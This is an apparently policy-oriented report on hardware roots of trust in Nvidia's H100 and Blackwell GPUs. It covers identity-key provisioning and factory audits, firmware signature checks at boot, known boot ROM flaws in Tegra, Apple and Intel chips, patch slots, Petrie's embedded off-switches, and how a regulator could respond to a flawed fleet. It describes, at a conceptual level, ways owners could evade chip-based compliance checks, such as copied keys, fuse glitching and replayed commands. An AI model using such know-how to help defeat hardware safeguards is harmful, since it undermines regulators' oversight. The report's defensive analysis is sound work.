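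Repetition alone uses more cells than necessary to reach the reliability in the last row. Real designs use codes in which each check bit depends on many key bits, often combined with a little repetition. For example, a BCH code can add 90 check bits to the 256 key bits and correct up to ten errors among the 346. If the chip also repeats each of those bits across seven cells, it needs 2,422 cells and fails about once in 200 million starts. This is over a hundred times more reliable than 33-fold repetition and uses less than a third of the cells.

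Helper data often sits in ordinary memory that the owner can read. This is harmless if every cell is equally likely to start as 0 or 1, because the stored bits then reveal nothing about the key. But suppose 60% of cells start as 1. The helper data copies the cells where the key bit is 0 and inverts them where it is 1, so a majority of ones suggests that the key bit is 0. Someone who guesses each key bit this way is right about 71% of the time with seven cells per bit, 79% with fifteen and 88% with 33. Repetition makes a biased PUF's key both more reliable and easier to guess. Designers have to measure the bias and remove it, or compress a longer secret into the final key. They also have to detect changes to the helper data, since an owner who can rewrite it can at least make the chip lose its identity at will.

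### What is known about Nvidia's identity key

Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into fuses on each H100 during silicon manufacturing, and that only SEC2, a security processor inside the GPU, can read it. They had to infer much of what SEC2 does from patents and experiments because its firmware is closed. *Nvidia Hopper H100*, by the confidential-computing software company Edgeless Systems, gives the same account of the fuses and adds that Nvidia's certificate authority issues a certificate for the matching public key.

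Each GPU's identity certificate is part of a chain of five. Nvidia's root certificate is at the top, followed by the model certificate and the provisioner's certificate. The provisioner signs the GPU's identity certificate, and the GPU's identity key signs a certificate for the key it uses in attestation reports. A verifier checks the whole chain before it reads a report. Anyone who controls the provisioner's signing key can make an ordinary computer pass as a genuine H100, so a regulator needs to know where that key is and who can use it.

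NVIDIA (2026) describes three levels of authority for another product, the switch trays that connect GPUs in its newer racks. There is a central root authority, a second authority at headquarters and a third level at the manufacturing facilities, which certifies devices directly. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists four of these factory authorities, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. If Nvidia treats GPUs in the same way, several factories can create new identities. That gives thieves more places to target, but Nvidia could also revoke one factory's authority without affecting chips from the others.

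The company's certificate system is fairly open in other respects. NVIDIA's public website for its Device Identity Services links to root certificates and certificate policies. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes an online service that reports the current status of a device certificate. Users have to specify the certificate, so they can use the service to check that a known chip's certificate is still good, but not to find out how many certificates NVIDIA has issued.

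Public accounts of the H100 don't make clear whether the GPU generates its own identity key or a machine injects it, since "burned into the fuses" could describe either. They also don't explain whether anyone keeps a copy of the key, who runs the provisioning equipment, how the fuses resist being read under a microscope, or what happens to the identity of a GPU that fails after receiving its certificate. Some of the answers may be in the certificate policies, which normally describe how an authority checks requests and guards its keys. Nvidia could give a regulator the rest in confidence. The missing details aren't evidence that the process is weak, but a regulator can't rely on the process without a description of it.

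The manufacturer also needs to lock the identity fuses, because programming them at the factory doesn't by itself prevent later changes. NVIDIA has told customers that its diagnostics can program fuses on Hopper GPUs after sale to shut off faulty memory channels permanently. This doesn't mean that anyone can change the identity fuses, which may have a separate lock. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* reported that someone had altered fuses on an older Nvidia card to turn it into a more powerful model, so a registry's entry for a chip's model could also become wrong after sale.

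### What an auditor would have to count

The mobile phone industry already audits factories that put secrets into chips. Each SIM card holds a key that lets it join a network, and operators buy the cards from suppliers whose factories they don't run. In *FS.05 SAS UP Methodology v10.0* (2023), the operators' trade association, GSMA, describes a scheme in which suppliers submit their production sites to specialist auditing companies. An audit typically takes one visit of several days. GSMA's *FS.18 SAS Consolidated Security Requirements and Guidelines v9.1* (2023) covers staff, buildings, keys and certificates, sensitive data, logistics and computer networks.

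A regulator could borrow most of this, but would want auditors who answer to it rather than to the vendor. Auditors who visit for a few days can't vouch for every chip the factory makes in the following year, so the regulator needs continuous counts from different parties. Suppose a foundry ships 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each.

| Dies | Number | What an auditor can compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
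| Made | 60,000 | The foundry's wafer shipments |
| Failed before receiving an identity | 15,000 | Test and destruction records |
| Received a certificate | 45,000 | The certificate authority's log |
| Failed after receiving a certificate | 2,000 | Revocations and destruction records |
| In stock | 1,000 | A physical count |
| Sold | 42,000 | Sales and export records |

The records must account for every die and every certificate. Each die either failed early or received a certificate, and each certified die was scrapped, stored or sold. If the log shows 45,200 certificates for 45,000 dies, 200 identities belong to no chip, and someone may be holding their keys in software. If 200 certificates are missing, there may be 200 working GPUs that the regulator doesn't know about.

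Totals can also balance when the records are false. A contractor could mark 300 good GPUs as failed and sell them privately. Revoking their certificates would stop them from passing attestation, but they could still train a model unless they needed a license to run. An auditor therefore has to watch scrap being destroyed, or at least examine a random sample. Caliptra chips can also enter a scrap state from any other stage, which erases the secrets in their fuses. A fuse can't be unset, so erasing a secret means setting all its remaining bits. Earlier in production, Titan dies leave the wafer with every feature disabled, which Cadence says deters wafer theft.

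Duplicates are harder to deal with. GSMA's *FS.04 SAS UP Standard v9.2* (2023) defines them as items that share information that should be unique. If a faulty machine injects the same key into two GPUs, the same public key appears twice in the registry and a simple search finds it. But if an insider copies a key and sells it, the registry still shows one key and one chip. The buyer can ship the real GPU abroad and use the copied key to make a cheap computer at home pass for it. The registry would not reveal this, so an inspector would have to look for the GPU in person. This is the best reason to insist that chips generate their own secrets and to have an auditor confirm that the provisioning software never releases them.

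Public records would let outsiders find mistakes that the vendor and the regulator both miss, as Parsovs did in Estonia. Chrome and Safari already reject a website's certificate unless its issuer has entered it in public logs. A regulator could likewise reject any GPU certificate missing from a log that the vendor can add to but not delete from. Vendors might object that the log would disclose their production figures. The regulator could then keep it confidential, but this would lose some of the outside scrutiny.

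A regulator could also issue its own certificates. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, lets a data-center operator certify a device when it arrives. After that, someone who breaks into the vendor's certificate authority can't create devices that the operator would accept. Caliptra also lets someone fuse a second random number into the chip on arrival. The operator then certifies a key that depends on both numbers, so a copy of the factory secret is no longer enough to imitate the chip.

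This plan assumes that the operator is honest. A regulated owner who had bought a copy of the factory secret and chosen the second number could compute the new key on any computer. An inspector would have to control that step and keep the number from the owner. The plan also requires the chip to accept outside certificates, and NVIDIA's products differ on this. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes spare slots for customers' certificates on the ConnectX-9 network card. For the separate root-of-trust chips that accompany some of its processors, NVIDIA (2026) supports only attestation certificates that lead back to its own root.

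## Checking firmware at power-on in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs

Nvidia introduced its Hopper generation of data-center GPUs, which includes the H100, in 2022. Hopper's successor, Blackwell, includes the B200. In both generations, the GPU's control processors start in a fixed order, and each one's firmware is checked before it runs. An owner who got their own firmware past one of these checks would control everything that starts afterward, including any license check or location report that a regulator had added.

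### From power-on to a working H100

Nvidia has published only high-level descriptions of the boot sequence. The clearest short account is a reply, attributed by Gu and colleagues to an Nvidia engineer, in a thread about the GPU's root of trust on the company's developer forum. Gu and colleagues' work and the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* provide most of the remaining detail.

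1. Some boards carry an external root-of-trust chip, the CEC1736 from the manufacturer Microchip. It starts first, controls the flash memory that holds the GPU's firmware, and checks the signature on the next processor's firmware.
2. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is inside the GPU. It starts from its own boot ROM as soon as the power comes on, without waiting for the server's main processor. The boot ROM checks the same firmware again, so on a board with the external chip an altered file has to pass two separate checks.
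3. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU. It initializes the hardware, allocates resources and takes commands from the driver, the host software that operates the GPU. Its firmware comes in two pieces, a small loader and a main program. The FSP checks the loader, and the loader checks the main program.
4. SEC2, which works mainly for confidential-computing mode, starts last. The forum reply has the GSP starting it, but this happens inside the GPU, where Gu and colleagues couldn't observe what the GSP checks.

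Each documented check is for a signature from Nvidia. Public descriptions give details of the key only for the loader, and those details are incomplete.

### Signed files from an untrusted host

Nvidia normally ships the GSP's firmware with the driver, which makes it easy to update. The board's flash memory doesn't contain it. At each start, the driver unpacks the firmware and its loader into ordinary system memory, where the owner can read and change them. It then sends the FSP a message with the loader's location, a SHA-384 hash (similar to SHA-256 but longer), a 3072-bit RSA public key and a signature.

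The FSP copies the loader and verifies its signature before letting it run. The loader then does the same with the main program, which it copies into GPU memory. Copying is important because if the FSP checked a file in system memory and ran it from there, the owner could replace the file just after the check. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, once the firmware has loaded, hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset.

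The host driver therefore doesn't have to be trusted for this purpose. Nvidia has published the source code of its kernel driver, so an owner can rewrite it, but a rewritten driver can't sign altered firmware. It could withhold the firmware, but then the GSP would not start. That failure is good for a regulator, because it leaves the owner with a GPU that does no work.

The public key arrives in the same message as the file. If the FSP accepted any key the host supplied, an owner could sign altered firmware with their own key. The FSP must therefore also compare the key with something already fixed in the chip, such as a hash in the fuses. The Linux kernel documentation mentions only the check against the supplied key and hash, not this comparison. Nvidia has almost certainly included it, since the signature would be worthless without it, but someone evaluating the chip for a regulator should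 ask to see exactly how it works.

### The chip that some boards lack

The external chip is an extra layer, and whether it is present depends on the board. In its product brief for the plug-in card version of the H100, NVIDIA (2022) lists secure boot with the external chip as a supported feature. The forum reply includes the chip in the sequence only "if present".

Ampere, the generation before Hopper, shows most clearly what a board loses without this chip. During a severe shortage of an earlier Microchip part, Nvidia began selling versions of six Ampere cards without the chip, including one of the A100. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, these cards still had secure boot, secure firmware updates and rollback protection, because the GPU's internal root of trust provided them. The cards lost firmware attestation, key revocation and the ability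 to update firmware through the server's separate management channel.

Nvidia expected the internal protection to be enough for most customers, and it probably was for a company protecting its own servers. A regulator would want all three missing functions. Without key revocation, for example, an attacker might be able to use a stolen signing key on those cards for as long as they ran. Hopper moved more security functions into the GPU, so an H100 without the external chip may not lack the same functions. Still, the Ampere cards show that two cards with the same GPU can support different security guarantees. Nvidia gave the two versions different part numbers, which a regulator would need to record in its chip register.

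### How outsiders reconstructed the system

Gu and colleagues, six researchers at IBM and two at Ohio State University, used a server with eight H100s but tested one GPU at a time because their setup didn't yet support confidential computing across several GPUs.

The researchers recorded the messages that passed between the GPU and the software around it. They added logging code to Nvidia's open-source drivers. For Nvidia's closed software, they replaced a cryptography library it used with a modified copy that recorded each request for encryption or decryption. They then compared these records with Nvidia's patents and talks to work out what each processor did. This method gives good evidence about messages that cross the GPU's boundary, but it can't show what happens between two processors inside.

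The researchers also measured how much of the GPU a hostile host can see. A host normally controls a GPU by reading and writing registers, small storage locations for settings and status information. On the H100, the host reaches these registers through a 16-megabyte window of addresses. The researchers read the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential-computing mode off and then on.

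| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

About 333,000 fields returned a value with the mode off, but only 1,042 did with it on. The difference comes from a firewall that Nvidia calls the BAR0 Decoupler, which hides most registers from the host. Nvidia leaves a few visible so that data centers can manage the hardware. Nvidia doesn't publish the register specifications, so the researchers couldn't tell what most of the 1,042 fields do. They asked the company to explain why each must remain exposed.

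The scan supports Nvidia's account of the firewall, but it only tested reading. A regulator would care more about writing, since an owner who can change a register might be able to reset a counter or alter a limit. A zero could also mean either that the field is protected or that it does not exist. A useful follow-up would try to write to every field in both modes, with Nvidia's help in interpreting the results.

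### Which processor signs the report?

Gu and colleagues found conflicting answers about which processor performs attestation. Nvidia named the FSP in a 2023 talk but SEC2 in its patents. The researchers lean toward SEC2 and suspect that Nvidia moved the function as the design developed. According to the forum reply, however, the firmware of a third processor, the GSP, has a separate partition for signing attestation messages.

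Some of these accounts may be compatible. Only SEC2 can read the GPU's permanent identity key, but the GPU signs its reports with a different key, which it derives at start-up from a fused secret and firmware measurements. Another processor could conceivably use the signing key.

Gu and colleagues argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security, because both are inside the part of the GPU that a tenant has to trust. This is reasonable for a tenant, but the choice matters more to a regulator because it determines how much code could misuse the signing key if that code had a flaw. The GSP is the most exposed candidate because it takes commands from the driver throughout operation. The researchers decoded 1,588 types of command from Nvidia's software kit. If the GSP signs reports, a regulator has to rely on the isolation between the GSP's signing partition and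 everything else the GSP runs.

The researchers also found a weakness in that command channel. In confidential-computing mode, encryption protects the content of each command, but the data used to manage the queue stays in memory that the host can read and change. A malicious host might therefore be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands, though not forge them. A regulator's license or stop order sent through this channel would need its own serial number and expiry date so that the GPU could reject a repeated order and stop if an expected one never arrived. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to Nvidia before publishing.

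### What Blackwell changed

Blackwell's data-center chips seem to start the GSP through the FSP, as Hopper does, although Nvidia's driver contains code that can start it through SEC2 instead, beginning with Blackwell. Gu and colleagues took that code as a sign that Nvidia was concentrating its early security checks in SEC2. The Linux kernel documentation, however, gives one sequence for Hopper and Blackwell, in which the FSP authenticates the loader and SEC2 has no part in loading the GSP's firmware. *Hopper/Blackwell: select FSP Chain of Trust version* (Hubbard, 2026), a patch to a newer Linux driver, uses version 1 of the start-up message exchanged with the FSP for Hopper and version 2 for Blackwell, and it includes a file for GB100, the data-center design.

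Start-up through SEC2 does appear in an error log from a DGX Spark, a desktop computer with a smaller Blackwell chip. In the forum thread *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, the owner reported that the GPU worked for more than 40 hours before failing. After that, the log showed a SEC2 secure-boot timeout at every start, and the system found no GPU. Most likely, some smaller Blackwell products start through SEC2, while a B200 starts much as an H100 does. If so, a regulator who approved "Blackwell" as a single design would be approving two different start-up sequences.

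The clearer change is in the links between GPUs. GPUs training a large model constantly exchange data, and within a server they do so over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection. Hopper's mode for protecting eight GPUs together encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the main processor, but not NVLink traffic. Blackwell can encrypt both, though software support came later. In August 2025, the software still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per protected virtual machine (NVIDIA, 2025). By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had all eight B200s in a server working with encrypted links (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

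Blackwell also adds inline encryption of PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the main processor. At present, software on the main processor encrypts data and puts it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU then reads the data and decrypts it. With inline encryption, hardware at each end would encrypt the connection, and the GPU could access the virtual machine's protected memory directly. The main processor and any switch between it and the GPU must also support this.

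Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 white paper lists inline encryption as an option in one place and as a future option in another. Asad and Grunseid's machine was still using bounce buffers in June 2026, although Linux had gained initial support for PCIe link encryption that February. A buyer who sees "supports inline encryption" on a specification sheet should therefore ask which processors, drivers and firmware it works with today.

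### What the protected mode costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads on the same server with confidential-computing mode on and off. The mode reduced throughput by about 1–3% when running well-configured language models and by 30–40% when the configuration was poor. It reduced training throughput on eight GPUs by 10–13%, all of it from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. They didn't test whether the protection resists attack.

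If the training figure held in a larger cluster, requiring confidential computing in a 10,000-GPU data center would lose computing capacity equivalent to 1,000 to 1,300 GPUs. The loss could be higher, because the tests covered only one server. Large training runs usually rely on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets GPUs in different servers exchange data through their network cards without passing it through main memory. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list this feature as incompatible with confidential computing. So at least in that release, the mode was a poor fit for the training runs that most interest regulators.

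The Vera Rubin NVL72, from the generation after Blackwell, is a rack that combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 NVIDIA CPUs. NVIDIA says it is in full production. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection among these processors and is the first platform to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. A training run on 10,000 GPUs would fill about 139 such racks, so the network between racks would still need separate protection. Encrypting a connection also doesn't establish which firmware is running at either end, so a regulator would need the details of Rubin's start-up checks.

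AMD's Instinct accelerators, the main competitors to these GPUs, start up in a broadly similar way. A security processor checks firmware and loads it into other parts of the chip, and AMD's Linux driver supplies much of that firmware. A rule that depends on signed firmware could therefore apply to both companies' chips, but someone would need to check whether each Instinct model has an equivalent of Nvidia's register firewall or encrypted links before applying a rule that depends on those features.

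### Features that are always on

Nvidia's signature checks run whether or not confidential-computing mode is on, so an owner can't avoid them by leaving the mode off. Many of the other protections work only when the mode is on.

| Feature | Mode off | Mode on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature checks at start-up | Active | Active |
| Lock on firmware after loading | Active | Active |
| Firewall around most registers | Inactive | Active |
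| Block on host access to protected GPU memory | Inactive | Active |
| Encryption between main processor and GPU | Inactive | Active |
| Encryption between GPUs | Inactive | Active on Blackwell, absent on Hopper |
| Refusal of work until someone marks the GPU ready | Inactive | Active |

The last feature resembles a license check because, in the full protected mode, the driver accepts no work until someone sets a "GPU-Ready" bit, normally after the GPU has passed attestation. But the user can set the bit by hand, which is sensible when the check exists for the user's benefit. According to Nvidia's release notes, the driver also enforces the check, and the driver runs on the owner's machine. A regulator could use the same idea but would have to move the decision into signed GPU firmware and require a signature that the owner can't produce.

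The mode is one of several settings the FSP manages, along with memory error correction and NVLink configuration. Software can change these settings without replacing firmware, so a regulator can't assume that a GPU is still in the mode it left the factory in.

### What a firmware update alone could add

Requiring a second signature is probably the easiest addition. New FSP firmware could contain a regulator's public key and refuse any loader not signed by both Nvidia and the regulator, and the loader could check the main program the same way. This would work in either mode and need no new circuits. It would delay updates, including urgent security fixes, because the regulator would have to review each new version of the GSP's firmware. Nvidia could also remove the requirement by signing FSP firmware without it, so the regulator would still depend on the company's cooperation or on a law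 that compels it.

A basic license check also looks feasible. The GSP initializes the GPU, so its firmware could stop initialization unless there is a valid license. Petrie's firmware design, described earlier, counts down a usage allowance and needs protected memory to preserve the count when the power goes off. Nvidia's firmware could do without that memory if it tied each license to a random number, as in Petrie's off-switch design, and generated a new number at every start. The GPU would then need a new license after each power cut, which is inconvenient but leaves the owner nothing to restore or replay. The firmware would also need a reliable way to stop a running job when the license ran out, and only Nvidia can say how much work that would take.

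Location checks need a fast signature more than new hardware. The GPU can already sign a report that includes a verifier's random number, so firmware could answer a location challenge in a similar way. However, each extra millisecond between challenge and reply adds 150 kilometers of uncertainty to the location estimate, and Nvidia designed its attestation for security rather than for a fast, steady response. Firmware engineers could write a shorter exchange for this purpose, but someone would then have to measure its delay on real GPUs.

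Counting operations is harder. The H100 has performance counters, but when confidential-computing mode is off, the host can read and change many of the GPU's registers, so an owner might be able to reset or disable a counter before the firmware reads it. When the mode is on, the firewall hides most registers from the host, but Nvidia also disables the counters. A firmware update might be able to switch on the firewall in ordinary operation or reserve some counters for the GSP. That depends on which protections the circuits allow firmware to control, which outsiders don't know. A firmware-only plan should therefore not include a signed operation count until Nvidia or an independent laboratory has demonstrated one.

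Blackwell's encrypted links could be a basis for RAND's Fixed Set, in which a chip communicates at high speed only with a preauthorized group. If two GPUs need shared keys to communicate, firmware could refuse to create keys for a GPU outside the group. But this encryption works only in confidential-computing mode, so the firmware would have to keep that mode on permanently, with the drawbacks for training already described. The firmware would also have to limit traffic through the network cards, or the owner could connect unauthorized GPUs that way. Hopper has no NVLink encryption to build on.

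Nvidia can install these additions on new GPUs before shipping them. On GPUs already in data centers, the owner chooses which driver to run and whether to update the flash memory, and both the old driver's firmware and the old flash contents carry valid Nvidia signatures. New FSP firmware could reject every GSP loader that lacked the regulator's additions, so one FSP update could solve much of this problem. The owner would have to install that update at least once, perhaps with an inspector present, and the chip would then have to reject older FSP firmware.

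## Choosing what goes into permanent boot code

Nvidia's Foundation Security Processor makes the first signature check inside the GPU, and the code in its boot ROM is fixed at manufacture. Nvidia can update the firmware on a GPU it sold years ago, but it can't correct a mistake in the boot ROM. An attacker can't alter the ROM code either, even with control of the server or a stolen Nvidia signing key.

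MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalog of threats to embedded devices, describes how a flaw in permanent boot code leaves devices vulnerable even after the flaw is publicly known, so their owners may have to replace them.

### Three flaws in permanent hardware

In April 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch console. It let people bypass secure boot and run unsigned code. The flaw affects some Tegra processors released before 2016, and an attacker needs physical access to the device's USB connection, according to the US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*. TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units* put the number of vulnerable consoles already in use at nearly 20 million.

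Nvidia and Nintendo could fix the flaw only in new consoles. Cisco, which used the same processor in video-conferencing equipment, could partly fix devices it had already sold. Cisco (2018) released an update that permanently disables the recovery mode containing the flaw, even if a customer returns to older software. This worked because Cisco's customers wanted the fix. Switch owners who wanted to run their own code had reason to keep the flaw, and a well-known console hacker quoted in Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018) advised them not to update at all.

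In September 2019, a researcher published an exploit for the boot ROM in Apple's A5 to A11 chips, which are in iPhones from the 4S to the X and in some iPads, watches and other devices. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates responses to security flaws, knew of no practical fix and concluded that only replacing the device guarantees immunity. The attack requires physical access, and its effects disappear when the phone restarts. An attacker without the owner's PIN or fingerprint also can't use it to read data protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor.

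These limits are much less reassuring for a regulator than for someone who gets a phone back from a stranger and can restart it, because a data-center owner always has physical access and can repeat the attack at every start.

In June 2026, the security firm Paradigm Shift disclosed another boot ROM flaw, this time in Apple's A12 and A13 chips. TechRepublic's *New Apple Exploit Exposes Millions of iPhones Worldwide, No Software Fix Available* (2026) reports that the A14 and later chips appear to be unaffected. Together, the two flaws cover nine consecutive generations of iPhone processor from a company with ample money and a strong interest in secure boot. A regulator should therefore expect some AI chips to have ROM flaws too, and researchers may find them only years after the chips go on sale.

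Intel's case was worse in that it put keys at risk. Intel's management engine is a small processor, usually in the chipset beside the main processor, that checks and loads firmware for other components. Intel (2020) explained that a hardware flaw, CVE-2019-0090, could let an attacker take control of the engine's ROM code and reach the chip's master key and attestation keys. The flaw affected eight chip families. In its security advisory, Intel rated the flaw 7.1 out of 10 and described an attacker with physical access.

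The ROM had no patching mechanism, so Intel issued firmware updates that block the known attacks. On four of the eight families, however, the hardware can't stop someone with physical access from putting the old firmware back. An update also can't make a copied key secret again. Intel says one possible consequence is that film and television companies stop trusting its copy protection for video "with no recovery". A regulator would have the same problem with attestation, because an owner who extracted the key before updating could keep using it to sign false reports.

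### Small ROMs and mathematical proofs

The simplest precaution is to put very little in the ROM beyond the signature check on the next piece of firmware. The Tegra attack and both Apple attacks went through a USB recovery mode, which lets a factory or repair shop revive a device whose stored software is damaged. If designers leave this mode out of the ROM, there is less code to get wrong, but a GPU with damaged flash memory may have to go back to a workshop.

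Suppose each line of code has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing an exploitable mistake. A ROM with 20,000 lines then has a 63% chance of containing at least one, while a ROM with 800 lines has a 4% chance. Most of the other 19,200 lines are still needed, but the vendor can fix mistakes in them if they are in updatable firmware.

A small program is also easier to verify formally, which means proving mathematically that it has some property for every possible input. In *Model checking boot code from AWS data centers*, Cook, Khazem and colleagues (2020) proved that the first code to run in Amazon's servers is memory safe, meaning that it never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Their tool checked the 783 lines that could run in about ten minutes. This was possible partly because each of the code's 98 loops has a known maximum length, so the tool could follow every loop to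 its end.

Memory safety rules out a large class of attacks, but a memory-safe program could still accept the wrong signature. *DICE* presents a verified implementation of the measured-boot standard of that name, which derives keys from a device secret and firmware hashes. Its developers proved that the program is memory safe, does what its specification requires, and doesn't leak secrets through its timing. Compared with an existing unverified version, it had little or no effect on code size or start-up time.

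Nvidia already uses such methods. AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025) describes how Nvidia's engineers write selected firmware in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs. AdaCore sells tools for SPARK. The engineers can prove that this firmware has no overflows or out-of-range memory accesses. Where it calls code in another language, they have to test what that code returns. A regulator would need to ask whether Nvidia has proved anything about the boot ROM of the Foundation Security Processor and, if so, exactly what.

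A proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as specified. *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (Moy, 2021) recounts how security researchers at Nvidia attacked firmware that the company had proved free of runtime errors. They found a flaw in RISC-V, the published instruction set that the processor follows, and got in by exploiting it with a physical attack on the chip. The proof still helped, because it forced skilled attackers to look elsewhere for a flaw.

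The other limit is labor, since manual verification of firmware takes a lot of it and is difficult to scale (Beyer, Chien and colleagues, *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, 2026). This is another reason to keep the permanent part small, because missed mistakes do the most harm there.

### Patch slots

A chip designer can also include a way to fix code in the ROM without changing the ROM itself. In a typical design, a patch slot holds a ROM address and a replacement instruction. When the processor reaches that address, the hardware supplies the replacement instead of the original.

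The Tegra X1 had such slots, stored in fuses, so new consoles could have the fix by July 2018, eleven weeks after the public disclosure. According to HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks*, the factory permanently closes the slots by blowing another fuse before the chip leaves. This prevents attackers from using them, but it also meant that nobody could repair the consoles already sold.

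If the slots stay open, anyone who can write to them can change the root of trust. Several microcontrollers from the chipmaker NXP had an undocumented patching feature that, according to NVD's *CVE-2021-31532*, allowed unsigned changes to the ROM. The changes disappeared at the next reset, but until then they altered code that customers believed to be permanent.

A safer version would accept only patches signed by the vendor. But the code that checks those signatures has to be permanent, so a flaw in it might be impossible to fix. Anyone who stole the patch-signing key could change the first code that every chip of the design runs. Cook and colleagues warn that any bug in a patching mechanism can leave a server vulnerable. An owner may also decline the patch, as the console hackers did.

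For a regulator, the best compromise is probably to close the patch slots at the factory unless the vendor has a way to force updates. If the slots stay open, each patch should need the regulator's signature as well as the vendor's. The chip's hardware should also include the slots' contents in its attestation report, since approving the ROM alone would no longer establish what code the chip runs first.

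NXP's customers learned of the feature only because one of them, the server maker Oxide Computer, found it while reverse-engineering the ROM of a chip it was reviewing (Abbott, 2021, *Exploiting Undocumented Hardware Blocks in the LPC55S69*). NXP had intended the feature for fixing bugs. If NXP had published the ROM's source code, as the open-source projects OpenTitan and Caliptra do, a reviewer could have found the feature with much less effort. Publishing the code also helps attackers, so it is most useful before manufacture, while the vendor can still correct the code. Someone then has to confirm that the ROM in the finished chip matches the published version.

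### Limiting the damage

Other precautions are meant to contain the damage if the ROM fails. A second chip can repeat the firmware check, as the external root of trust on some Nvidia boards does. In Intel's case, computers that used a separate security chip instead of the management engine's built-in one were better protected, because the flaw didn't affect Intel's technology for measuring software starting from the main processor on those machines. But an extra chip adds cost, and its wiring runs across the circuit board, where the owner can reach it. It also can't help if an attack enters the GPU by a path the chip doesn't monitor.

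Designers can build similar barriers inside the chip. Apple's boot ROM flaws didn't directly expose users' data because the Secure Enclave is separate from the main processor, although Paradigm Shift warned that its exploit makes attacks on the enclave easier. Intel's ROM handled the attestation keys itself, so anyone who controlled the ROM could access them. An AI chip could instead keep its device identity key in a circuit that signs reports but never releases the key, even to the boot ROM. An owner who broke the ROM could then run altered firmware on that chip but couldn't use another computer to impersonate it. The circuit would also have to measure the firmware itself, or the broken ROM could give it a false hash to sign. These protections require additional circuits that are as permanent as the ROM, and designers can make mistakes in those too.

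### Petrie's thousands of switches

Even with these precautions, an owner who gets past one ROM controls what the chip does next. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie's September 2025 proposal, aims to remove this single point of failure by spreading the license check over thousands of security blocks. Each block also does a small but essential job, such as routing data or adding numbers. A block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. To use the chip without a license, an attacker has to disable the checks in these blocks without disrupting the blocks' other work.

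The blocks take up little chip area. Each needs about 9,000 logic gates to check a license, so ten thousand would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of safely disabling any one block. The chance of disabling 1,000 of them on the same chip is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. This is strong protection against physical attacks, but the calculation works only if the attempts are independent. If all the blocks use the same circuit and it accepts a forged license, an attacker who discovers this can unlock every block on every chip. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs that rely on different cryptography with some that use no cryptography. In one design without cryptography, a block holds 10,000 secret bits, and each license must contain the 50 that the block requests.

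The authorizer's signing key is the larger weakness. Petrie hardwires the matching public key into the circuit, so nobody can tamper with it or replace it. The main design has no secret on the chip to steal, but if a thief copies the signing key, every chip with the matching public key will permanently accept the thief's licenses. If someone destroys every copy of the signing key, those chips will permanently stop working. Petrie would require several parties to cooperate in signing, keep backups in different places, and use different keys for different batches of chips. Each new hardwired key requires changing the pattern used to manufacture the chip, so batches would probably be large.

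Several practical problems remain. Someone could add a backdoor during design or manufacture, so Petrie proposes that auditors take apart and photograph a sample of chips. Each license request would send out about 10 kilobytes of data, which operators of isolated data centers may not like. Designing the chips would take years, and replacing older ones would take even longer. The blocks control only whether a chip works. They don't establish which firmware it runs or where it is, so they would supplement a root of trust but couldn't replace it.

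### When a flaw appears in a deployed fleet

Suppose a country has 100,000 GPUs of one design, and researchers publish a flaw in the boot ROM. The regulator can have the GPUs replaced, inspect them, restrict their use, or accept the risk. At an assumed $30,000 each, replacing them all would cost $3 billion. How long that takes depends on how quickly the vendor can supply corrected GPUs.

| Replacements per month | Riskiest 20,000 replaced | Still flawed after a year | All replaced |
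| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 10 months | 76,000 | 50 months |
| 4,000 | 5 months | 52,000 | 25 months |
| 10,000 | 2 months | None | 10 months |

These periods start when corrected GPUs become available. That might take weeks if the chip has factory patch slots, as the Tegra X1 does, but redesigning the ROM could take many months. At 4,000 replacements a month, the order matters a great deal, and the regulator should probably begin with GPUs in places its inspectors can't visit.

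Inspectors can check for attacks during the wait, but reading the firmware may not be enough. If the attack disappears at a restart, as it did on the older iPhones, an owner can restart the servers before the inspector arrives. When the attack requires physical access, inspectors can seal the 12,500 servers and check the seals. If the owner has opened 1% of the servers, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 5% chance of missing every opened one. Seals don't help if the flaw is in code that reads messages from the host server, because the owner could then attack the GPU without opening the server.

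The regulator could also restrict the flawed GPUs to inspected sites, ban their resale, or limit how many an owner may connect for training. It would have to enforce these limits by checking buildings, cables and sales records, because it could no longer trust reports from the GPUs.

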